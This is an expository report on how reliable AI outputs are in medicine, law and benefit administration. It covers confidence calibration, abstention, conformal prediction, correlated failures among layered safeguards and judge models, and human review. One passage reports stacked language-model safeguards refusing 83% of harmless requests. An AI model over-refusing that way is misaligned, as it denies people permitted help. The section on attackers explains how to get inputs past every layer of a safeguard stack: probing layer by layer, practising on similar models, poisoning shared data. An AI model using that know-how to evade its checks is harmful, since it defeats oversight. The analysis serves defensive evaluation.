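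### How well does a language model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Researchers usually score the replies by the *expected calibration error*. They sort $n$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps:

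$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If a system gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right, its calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models the same 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and had each model rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.060, compared with 0.063 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, at 90.4%, but its calibration error was 0.094 because it was overconfident. GPT-4o had the highest error, 0.127. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to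 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance can move a measured accuracy of 90% by about three percentage points, so the 0.041 error may be mostly noise.

Boie and colleagues also write that an error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten. This doesn't follow. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same error, but its confidence is too low.

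Exam questions may also show the models at their best. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models on general reasoning tasks. They were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Medical results fit this pattern. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* estimated confidence from how well a model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question repeatedly. By this measure, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models of the time were overconfident despite low accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found every model in three families overconfident on questions about medical images, and larger models no better than small ones.

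Engineers can reduce errors in a model's confidence estimates. They can use the probability that the model assigns to its answer while generating it, instead of asking the model to rate its own confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that this probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence for every model tested. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models with a penalty for miscalibration, which cut their calibration error on medical image questions by at least 60% without loss of accuracy.

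To show when a system is likely to be wrong, its confidence has to differ between right and wrong answers, even if its calibration error is low. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier on 1,965 questions. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong, and no model had a gap of more than six points. One small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Newer models probably separate the two better, but a buyer may have trouble checking, since *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, found that only a minority of studies report calibration.

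The evidence from law is thinner. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer chatbots 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict with a confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 cases, Perplexity in 9 and ChatGPT in 4. All three did poorly on ten cases that turned mainly on a 2018 change in the law. The researchers suspect this is because older judgments outnumber newer ones in the training data. The test counts confident errors without comparing them with confident correct answers, so it doesn't measure calibration. The prompt also told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised the confidence scores.

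### Abstention

A system with useful confidence scores can abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a benefit agency's model answers 1,000 questions about claims, 60 of them wrongly, and its confidence is well calibrated. The agency can choose among these thresholds:

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers | Correct answers withheld |
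|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 30 | 3.3% | 70 |
| 0.95 | 750 | 15 | 2.0% | 205 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 445 |

(Papers on abstention call the share of questions answered "coverage", a word that has a different meaning here.)

In the first step, staff review 100 questions and prevent 30 errors. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 sends them another 250 questions but prevents only 10 more errors. These gains depend on how consistently wrong answers get lower confidence than correct ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, withholding half the answers would still leave an error rate of 6% among the rest.

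Models often answer when they shouldn't. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, took 5,314 questions that ask which legal point a US court cited a case for. He removed the right answer from 1,670 of them and added the option "none of the listed holdings". When the right answer was missing, six general-purpose language models picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of cases. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in only 30%. But Jev also abstained on 26% of the questions whose right answer was listed, compared with fewer than 8% for the language models.

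Whether to use a second model as a check depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When Demir accepted the answer of the best language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only if a second model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is $k$ times as bad as a needless review, the check is worthwhile when $9.0k > 9.7$, which means $k$ must exceed about 1.1. The check looks worthwhile, since courts fine lawyers for wrong citations and a review takes a few minutes.

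*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates two kinds of abstention, asking for missing information and handing the case to someone else. In an emergency department, a system might ask for a blood test or hand the case to a doctor.

When a system abstains on some cases, an institution can get a statistical guarantee on the accuracy of the answers it still gives. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a method that uses past cases to choose a confidence threshold. With a stated probability, the accuracy of answers above that threshold is at least a chosen level. This guarantee holds only for ordinary inputs, and the earlier guarantee for abstaining under attack needs a different method. A stricter threshold also leaves fewer past cases above it, so beyond some point raising the threshold lowers the accuracy that the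 method can guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a system can give several possible answers. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing the set so that it contains the true answer at a stated rate, however good or bad the model is. The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, works as follows for a skin clinic whose model assigns probabilities to seven diagnoses, with an error allowance $\alpha$ of 10%:

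1. Set aside 999 past patients whose diagnoses doctors have established and whose photographs the model never saw in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take number $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ from the bottom. With $n = 999$, this is $0.9 \times 1000$, the 900th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
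4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient 0.60 for an ordinary mole, 0.25 for melanoma, and less than 0.15 for everything else, the set is {mole, melanoma}.

To prove the guarantee, we add the new patient's score for her true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, to the other 999. If she is a patient like the others, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Her true diagnosis is in the set if her rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are larger. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, so the set has to contain all seven diagnoses.

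The method also works for numerical predictions. If a model predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, the score is the distance between prediction and outcome, and the set is an interval around the prediction.

"A patient like the others" means that the cases are *exchangeable*: reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves the guarantee under this assumption, which is slightly weaker than assuming that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Shuffled records from one clinic and one year meet the assumption, but it may not hold when last year's records are followed by this year's patients.

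The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as over patients, so a clinic with an unlucky set can have lower coverage. A second result by Vovk shows that with 999 calibration cases, the clinic can be 95% confident that its true coverage is at least about 88%.

### What the average hides

Suppose the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in one group, who make up nine tenths of the total, and for 45% of the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is

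$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%,$$

and the clinic has kept its promise.

Mehrtens and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a standard collection of skin photographs with seven diagnoses. Overall coverage was on target, but coverage was above target for ordinary moles, the most common diagnosis, and below target for every other diagnosis, including melanoma.

A set with only one answer isn't necessarily reliable, although some published studies treat it that way. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to such sets separately. If the only labels are "harmless" and "suspicious", a system can reach 90% coverage by giving both labels to 90% of patients and a single wrong label to the other 10%, which makes every definite answer wrong. In practice, single answers are usually more accurate than the rest, but that depends on the model, and conformal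 prediction doesn't ensure it.

### Why no method can promise coverage for each patient

A patient would prefer a guarantee about people with exactly her record. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (*Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, 2012) each proved that no useful method can give one without assumptions about the data.

A 90% guarantee for one particular patient is difficult because her detailed record is practically unique. The world may be as the data suggest, or it may be identical except that patients whose records are extremely close to hers have a rare infection. If "extremely close" is close enough, the 999 calibration cases will almost certainly include no such patient, so the data look the same in both worlds and the method gives her the same set. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, the set must include the infection about 90% of the time in the first world too. The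 same argument applies to every other diagnosis, so with seven diagnoses the set must contain at least $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$ of them on average. For numerical predictions, the interval becomes infinitely long.

The proof doesn't apply to records that recur. If a record contains only sex and age group, the clinic can collect records from many patients with each combination and calibrate separately for each combination.

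In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a method can give a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however the group is defined. Aiming for 99% coverage overall is a crude way to do this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, 1% of all patients is at most 10% of the group. They proved that, for numerical predictions, essentially no method can do better, so the guarantee requires intervals wide enough for 99% coverage, which will generally be much wider than those for 90%.

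One improvement is to restrict the groups, for example to patients whose measurements are within some distance of one another. But a theorem in the same paper shows that, for records with $d$ measurements, this is no better than the crude method until the number of cases exceeds about $d/2$. For ten vital signs, that is only about five cases. Each of the clinic's photographs consists of 150,528 numbers, so if the clinic used them to predict the thickness of a melanoma, for example, it would need more than 75,000 cases before the restriction began to help.

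The other option is to assume that patients with similar records have similar outcomes. Under this assumption and a few technical conditions, Lei and Wasserman's method gets arbitrarily close to coverage for each individual as the data grow. The assumption is often reasonable, but the clinic can't confirm it from a finite number of cases, and it doesn't determine how many cases are enough.

### When new cases differ from old ones

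Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. In the example with 95% and 45% coverage, suppose the smaller group is the patients with melanoma. If family doctors start referring only worrying cases to the clinic, and melanomas rise from 10% of patients to 40%, coverage falls to $0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 45\% = 75\%$, even though neither the model nor the appearance of melanomas has changed. Mehrtens and colleagues saw coverage for tissue images drop below its target after a similar change in the mix of cases, and also when the images came from hospitals that hadn't supplied training data.

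Coverage can fall far below its target when the data change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models on patients from a different hospital database. The models' prediction sets were supposed to contain the true answer for 90% of patients, but their actual coverage was 22% to 25%. Two of the models gave nearly every patient a single answer, which looked decisive but was wrong about three times in four. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared data from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Coverage for different tasks ranged from 84% to nearly 100% on the earlier data and from 12% to 100% on the later data. Standard tests for distribution shift raised an alarm for every task, so they couldn't distinguish the tasks where coverage fell sharply from those where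 it stayed high.

According to the kidney study, a fall in coverage has the advantage of being an easily understood warning. But a hospital can measure coverage only after it learns the true diagnoses, and by then it has already treated the patients.

Attacks also break the assumption, because an attacker doesn't draw cases at random. Someone who can alter a photograph can keep altering it until the true diagnosis scores above 0.85 and is removed from the set. If attackers do this to 100 of 100,000 patients' photographs, average coverage falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even though the guarantee has failed for all 100 patients.

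### Repairs

The most direct fix is to recalibrate on new cases. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage with 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals. However, every new site and every later change requires its own labelled images.

*Weighted* methods reuse the old cases, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. If melanomas rise from 10% to 40% of patients, each old melanoma gets a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of 2/3. This restores average coverage if the clinic knows the new mix and nothing else has changed. But it reduces the effective sample size, and by the usual formula for weighted samples, the 999 cases are now equivalent to about 500 unweighted ones.

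A clinic with no new labels can use the model's own guesses instead. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) report in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that a refined version of this method reduces the loss of coverage but produces larger prediction sets.

*Adaptive* methods adjust the error allowance after each case. Let $\alpha_t$ be the allowance for case $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. Then

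$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so over a long run about one set in ten misses, whatever the order of the cases and even if an attacker chooses them. But this is a weak promise about any one patient. A system could keep it by listing every diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth. In the COVID-19 study, an adaptive method did restore average coverage, at a substantial cost in how informative the sets were. The method also needs the truth soon after each case, which courts never get for defendants they keep in jail.

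*Group-wise* methods set a separate threshold for each group, or for each diagnosis. Vovk shows that if the clinic compares possible melanomas only with past melanomas, it gets 90% coverage among patients who have melanoma. If every diagnosis has 90% coverage, overall coverage stays at 90% even when the mix of diagnoses changes. These methods again need more data. With 99 melanomas among the calibration cases, the clinic can be 95% confident only that coverage for melanoma is at least about 85%. A separate threshold for every combination of diagnosis, sex, age and skin colour would leave many groups with almost no cases. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a clinic with enough data for all these thresholds might do better to train the model on it.

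Conformal *risk control* replaces the count of misses with another measure of harm, provided that larger sets never increase that harm. The clinic could count a missed melanoma as 1 and any other miss as 0.1, or, for a program that outlines tumours, use the share of the tumour outside the outline. The clinic then uses the smallest sets that keep the average harm below a limit. This measure is more relevant to patients, but the limit still applies only to the average, and the basic form of the method still assumes exchangeable cases.

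### The right diagnosis and the right treatment

A doctor can't decide what to do from the set alone, even when it contains the true diagnosis. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin diagnoses as benign or malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most of the sets included both.

To act on a set, a doctor has to consider how much harm each mistake would do. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a rule for cautious decision makers who know only the set. They find each action's worst outcome among the diagnoses in the set, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose an unnecessary biopsy does 1 unit of harm and an untreated melanoma does 100. For the patient with the set {mole, melanoma}, the worst outcome is 1 unit of harm from a biopsy and 100 from sending her home, so a doctor following the rule would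 choose the biopsy.

Suppose a patient has a 0.90 probability of a mole and a 0.08 probability of melanoma. Her prediction set contains only "mole", so the same rule sends her home. If the probabilities are accurate, sending her home does an expected 8 units of harm, eight times as much as a biopsy. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) finds that the best action sometimes has to guard against severe harms from outcomes outside the set.

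Choosing a treatment adds a further difficulty, because the doctor needs to know what would happen to this patient under each option. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore uses a separate set of likely outcomes for each possible action. But past records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. If doctors operated mainly on patients strong enough for surgery, those patients aren't exchangeable with the frail man who is asking whether he should have the operation.

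## How much protection do several layers give together?

An institution that doubts one layer can add another. If two layers miss cases independently, their miss rates multiply. Suppose the imaginary hospital has two independent checks for urgent patients whom the model has labelled "can wait", and each check misses 10% of them. The second check then misses 10% of the patients the first one missed, so 1% get past both.

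Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the calculation to ten layers. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If every layer fails on exactly the same cases, all ten together still fail 10% of the time, as often as a single layer.

### Two layers that share some failures

Most real pairs lie between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that receive the same input. If the layers miss with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss is

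$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ between two layers' misses is zero if they miss independently and positive if they tend to miss the same cases, which is called *correlated failure*. If each layer misses 10% of the patients it should catch and $\rho = 0.4$, the fraction missed by both is $0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.09 = 0.046$, or 4.6%. This is more than four times the 1% that both would miss if their misses were independent.

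The second check still helps. Of every 1,000 wrongly labelled patients, the first check misses 100, and the second catches 54 of those. It would have caught 90 if the two checks' misses were independent. When two layers have the same miss rate, the second always provides $1-\rho$ of the benefit it would provide if their misses were independent, which is 60% here.

If two checks have different miss rates, the second can add no protection even when their misses are only moderately correlated. Suppose the first check misses 10% of patients, and the second misses those same patients and another 20% of all patients. The second check then catches none of the patients the first missed, although $\rho$ is only 0.51.

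### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers were debating whether redundant programs fail independently long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out independently. But identical copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so the teams have to write different versions. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the benefit depends on how far design faults cause independent failures.

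Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) later repeated the experiment and describe its original design in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same document, without communicating. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's output.

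Many more inputs defeated two or more versions than each version's own failure rate would predict if the failures were independent. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the versions as individually extremely reliable, so the shared failures weren't just a sign of careless programming. A few kinds of mistake, most of them in the geometry, caused the majority of the shared failures.

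Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work and stressed that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The experiment refutes the assumption that engineers can simply multiply failure rates, but it doesn't show that voting is useless. Les Hatton later argued that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated.

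The dispute matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in ten billion. But after a million tests without a joint failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the joint rate is below about three in a million, which is 30,000 times the rate expected under independence.

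### Why hard cases defeat several layers

Programmers who never meet can still make the same mistake, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee turned this into a mathematical model, which Ghanem (2026) applies to AI systems in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ be the probabilities that two layers miss case $x$. Even if the layers have no influence on each other, the probability that both miss a random case is

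$$\mathbb{E}[m_1]\,\mathbb{E}[m_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2).$$

The first term is the product of the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other.

Suppose a tenth of the hospital's wrongly labelled patients have unusual symptoms, like the woman with the aching jaw, and each check misses 67% of them but only 3.7% of the rest, or 10% overall. Both checks then miss $0.1 \times 0.67^2 + 0.9 \times 0.037^2 = 4.6\%$ of the wrongly labelled patients, the same as with $\rho = 0.4$ above. This would be true even if the two checks came from different companies and shared no code.

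Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, which may be error-prone on different cases. If the second check were less reliable on a different tenth of the patients, both checks would miss only 0.6% of patients, compared with the 1% expected under independence. Deliberate diversity can therefore beat independence in principle, but designers first have to find two methods that are error-prone on different cases.

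### The experiment again, with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original missile specification to coding agents, which are language models that write and test software. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

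Two faulty programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were written in different programming languages. This happened in 81 of the 146 such pairs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form an obtuse triangle.

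Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 in a million for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once in a million.

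### Shared errors among language models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Of the rest, 88% were fully correct by their measure, rising to 90% with a majority vote of three programs and 91% with five. To judge these gains, they calculated

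$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{actual gain from voting}}{\text{gain expected if failures were independent}}.$$

This was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, but only 0.24 when all five programs came from the same model. No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair of models reached 97%, while one of the two reached 98% alone. An institution should therefore compare a proposed group of models with its best member, because weaker models can outvote a better one.

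Contest programs differ greatly from medical or legal judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

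Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, they count as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most, because they have fewer real errors. Mistakes in the key probably don't explain the whole result, since almost every pair, including pairs of weak models, agreed more often than chance.

The same researchers had 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions. They simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with $0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$ if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But it shows that applying to 20 employers who use different models can give an applicant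 far fewer than 20 independent chances.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure extends an older one,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}},$$

where $c$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would match in this way on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 89.2%, $\kappa$ is $0.072/0.18 = 0.4$. For two models with the same error rate, $\kappa$ equals the $\rho$ in the formula for two layers. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar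 mistakes.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite, that stronger models had more distinctive failures. This may be because Goel's group compared each model with others of similar capability, whereas Nogueira's group mostly compared strong models with weaker ones, whose simpler mistakes the strong models avoided. A hospital that wants a second model as good as its first is in a situation closer to Goel's comparison, so it should probably expect many shared errors. None of these three studies covers the newest models, so the hospital would have to measure how often the two models it plans to use make the same errors.

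### Using one model to check another

The benefit agency's model from the previous section gets 60 of 1,000 questions wrong. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and the agency runs a second model with the same error rate on the same questions. Staff review every question on which the two models disagree.

If the models' errors are independent, the second model is also wrong on about 4 of the 60 and picks the same wrong answer on about one, so the check exposes about 59 errors. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the 60 and, as in Kim's first set, picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 18 errors get through. The check still exposes 42 and may well be worth doing, but the agency would be mistaken to treat agreement as near-proof that an answer is correct.

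The second model often grades an answer instead of producing its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

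Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. When a judge and the model it is grading reach the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. An agency that uses one model to estimate another's error rate may therefore get a figure that is much too low. Judges also understated the accuracy of better models, because they marked some correct answers as wrong. Kim's group recommends correcting the estimate for each pair of models, using cases with known answers.

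Ghanem proposes a way to measure how independent a checker is from the model. Staff plant errors in some files and compare the checker's miss rate on those with its miss rate on the model's errors. If the checker misses 12% of the planted errors and 46% of the model's, the ratio is 3.8. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The planted errors need to be about as hard to spot as the model's, or the ratio will partly measure a difference in difficulty.

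### Attackers search for shared weaknesses

Like a coverage guarantee, a miss rate describes cases drawn at random, whereas an attacker chooses the case.

Suppose five layers each miss 10% of attacks in a test, and their misses are independent. Together they would miss one attack in 100,000. That would be the success rate of someone who submitted attacks at random from the test collection, but an attacker needs to find only one input that passes all five layers. Reusing that input may then succeed close to 100% of the time.

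The search may also take far fewer than 100,000 attempts. If each rejection shows which layer caused it, and changes that get an input past one layer don't make another reject it, the person searching can work on the layers one at a time. At ten attempts per layer, five layers would take about 50 attempts. Institutions can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer rejects an input.

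Layers with a common origin make the search easier still. Ghanem cites Demontis and others, who found that inputs designed to fool one model also fool others to the extent that the models are similar. An attacker can therefore practise privately on a similar model. If several layers learned from the same public data, poisoning that data can affect them all. The layers may also depend on the same record. For example, anyone who can change a child's recorded weight can mislead both a dosing model and its maximum-dose rule.

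Multiplying the layers' failure rates can also underestimate a stack's protection. To get a letter past one layer, an attacker may have to distort it so much that another layer detects the change. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore point out that results from attacks on separate layers don't predict the result for the whole stack in either direction. Only a test of the assembled system by someone who knows how it works gives direct evidence of its protection.

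### False alarms accumulate

Each layer can also stop cases that it should have let through. If five layers each independently stop 2% of good cases, $0.98^5 = 90.4\%$ of good cases pass all five, and the layers stop the other 9.6%. For a hospital with 100,000 patients a year, this means about 26 needless interruptions a day.

Correlation between layers reduces the total number of good cases stopped by false alarms. If all five layers raise false alarms on the same patients, together they stop only 2% of good cases, compared with 10% if their false alarms never coincide. The ideal layers would therefore miss different errors but raise false alarms on the same good cases.

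The hospital could also require two flags before it stops a case. The table compares the two rules for five layers that each miss 10% of wrong labels and raise independent false alarms on 2% of correct ones. The last row uses the earlier example, in which each layer misses 67% of the patients with unusual symptoms and 3.7% of the rest.

| | Stop after one flag | Stop after two flags |
|---|---|---|
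| Correct labels stopped | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Wrong labels missed, independent layers | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Wrong labels missed, shared hard cases | 1.4% | 4.7% |

If the layers failed independently, the two-flag rule would be a good trade-off, since it would avoid nearly all the false alarms and miss only about one wrong label in 2,000. When the layers find the same cases hard, it misses about one in 21. The one-flag rule also does over a thousand times worse than it would if the layers were independent. The hospital can't sensibly choose between the rules until it knows how much the layers' failures overlap.

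In August 2026 Alotaibi and Ahmed reported that seven stacked safeguards for language models did not fail independently. In their tests, the stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate layers.

### What makes layers different

Superficial variety among programs adds little protection. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of three programs had an effectiveness of 0.44 when the programs came from different models, compared with 0.27 when they came from one model. Changing the programming language raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, while changing the prompt style raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. The choice of models matters a great deal. The least correlated pair of models reached 0.59 in groups of three programs and 0.69 in groups of five, while groups of five from one pair of weak models did worse than that pair's average program did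 alone.

Buying from two vendors doesn't guarantee different models. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. Vendors may train on much the same public text or start from the same base model. An agency can ask about this, but it will learn more by comparing the two models' mistakes on its own cases.

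A layer that uses different information probably adds more protection than one that rereads the same record. A second model given the same fields would probably also have missed the woman with the aching jaw, whereas a blood test could have shown damage to her heart. Cases that are hard for a model that reads symptoms aren't necessarily hard for a laboratory test, which is the situation Littlewood and Miller described.

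Ghanem argues that checks from outside machine learning, such as conventional program analysers and formal proofs, don't share a language model's learned assumptions, so they are independent of it for the faults they cover. But each check covers only some faults. An analyser that looks for memory errors, for example, won't detect that a program gives the wrong people access to a file. Ghanem argues mainly from how these checks work, and he presents failure that spans building, defending and testing software as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

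Using different kinds of layers cannot fix a wrong or unclear specification that they all share. Some of the failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. If a hospital's definition of "urgent" leaves out a dangerous condition, two models, a rule and a proof can all be correct by that definition, and a patient with the condition can still be sent to the waiting room.

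Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prioritize safety techniques that fail in different ways from existing ones, even if the new techniques fail more often. The same applies to buying a second check. If the first check misses 10% of wrong labels, adding another that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, leaves 4.6% of wrong labels undetected. Adding an independent check that misses 30% leaves only 3% undetected, so a buyer who compared the two products by their separate miss rates would choose the wrong one.

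## Does human review catch the errors that remain?

In most high-stakes systems, the last layer of defence is a person. An output that has passed the detectors, the uncertainty estimate and perhaps a second model goes to a nurse, a caseworker or an officer for review. To correct a wrong output, the reviewer must notice that something may be wrong, have time to investigate, know the right answer or be able to find it, and have the authority to overrule the model.

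Some errors get through at each step. Suppose the triage nurse at the imaginary hospital suspects 60% of the wrong labels, has time to look into 80% of those, finds the right answer for 70% of the ones she looks into, and then overrules the label in 90% of those cases. She corrects only $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 30\%$ of the model's errors, although she does fairly well at every step.

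Time is often the scarcest of these. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), doctors who diagnosed written cases with a language model took about 11 minutes per case. At that rate, reviewing the hospital's 274 daily arrivals would take about 50 hours a day. Triage nurses have to work much faster, so their review is probably weaker than the kind researchers usually measure.

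Errors are hard to notice when nearly every warning is false. In Military Times, the engineer Mikey Dickerson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It often stopped with an obscure error message until the operator pressed a key. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to pressing the key, sometimes hundreds of times a day. The machine's software had serious faults, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal.

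### Is a reviewed model better than the model alone?

Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and $s$ the share of its right answers that they spoil. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s,$$

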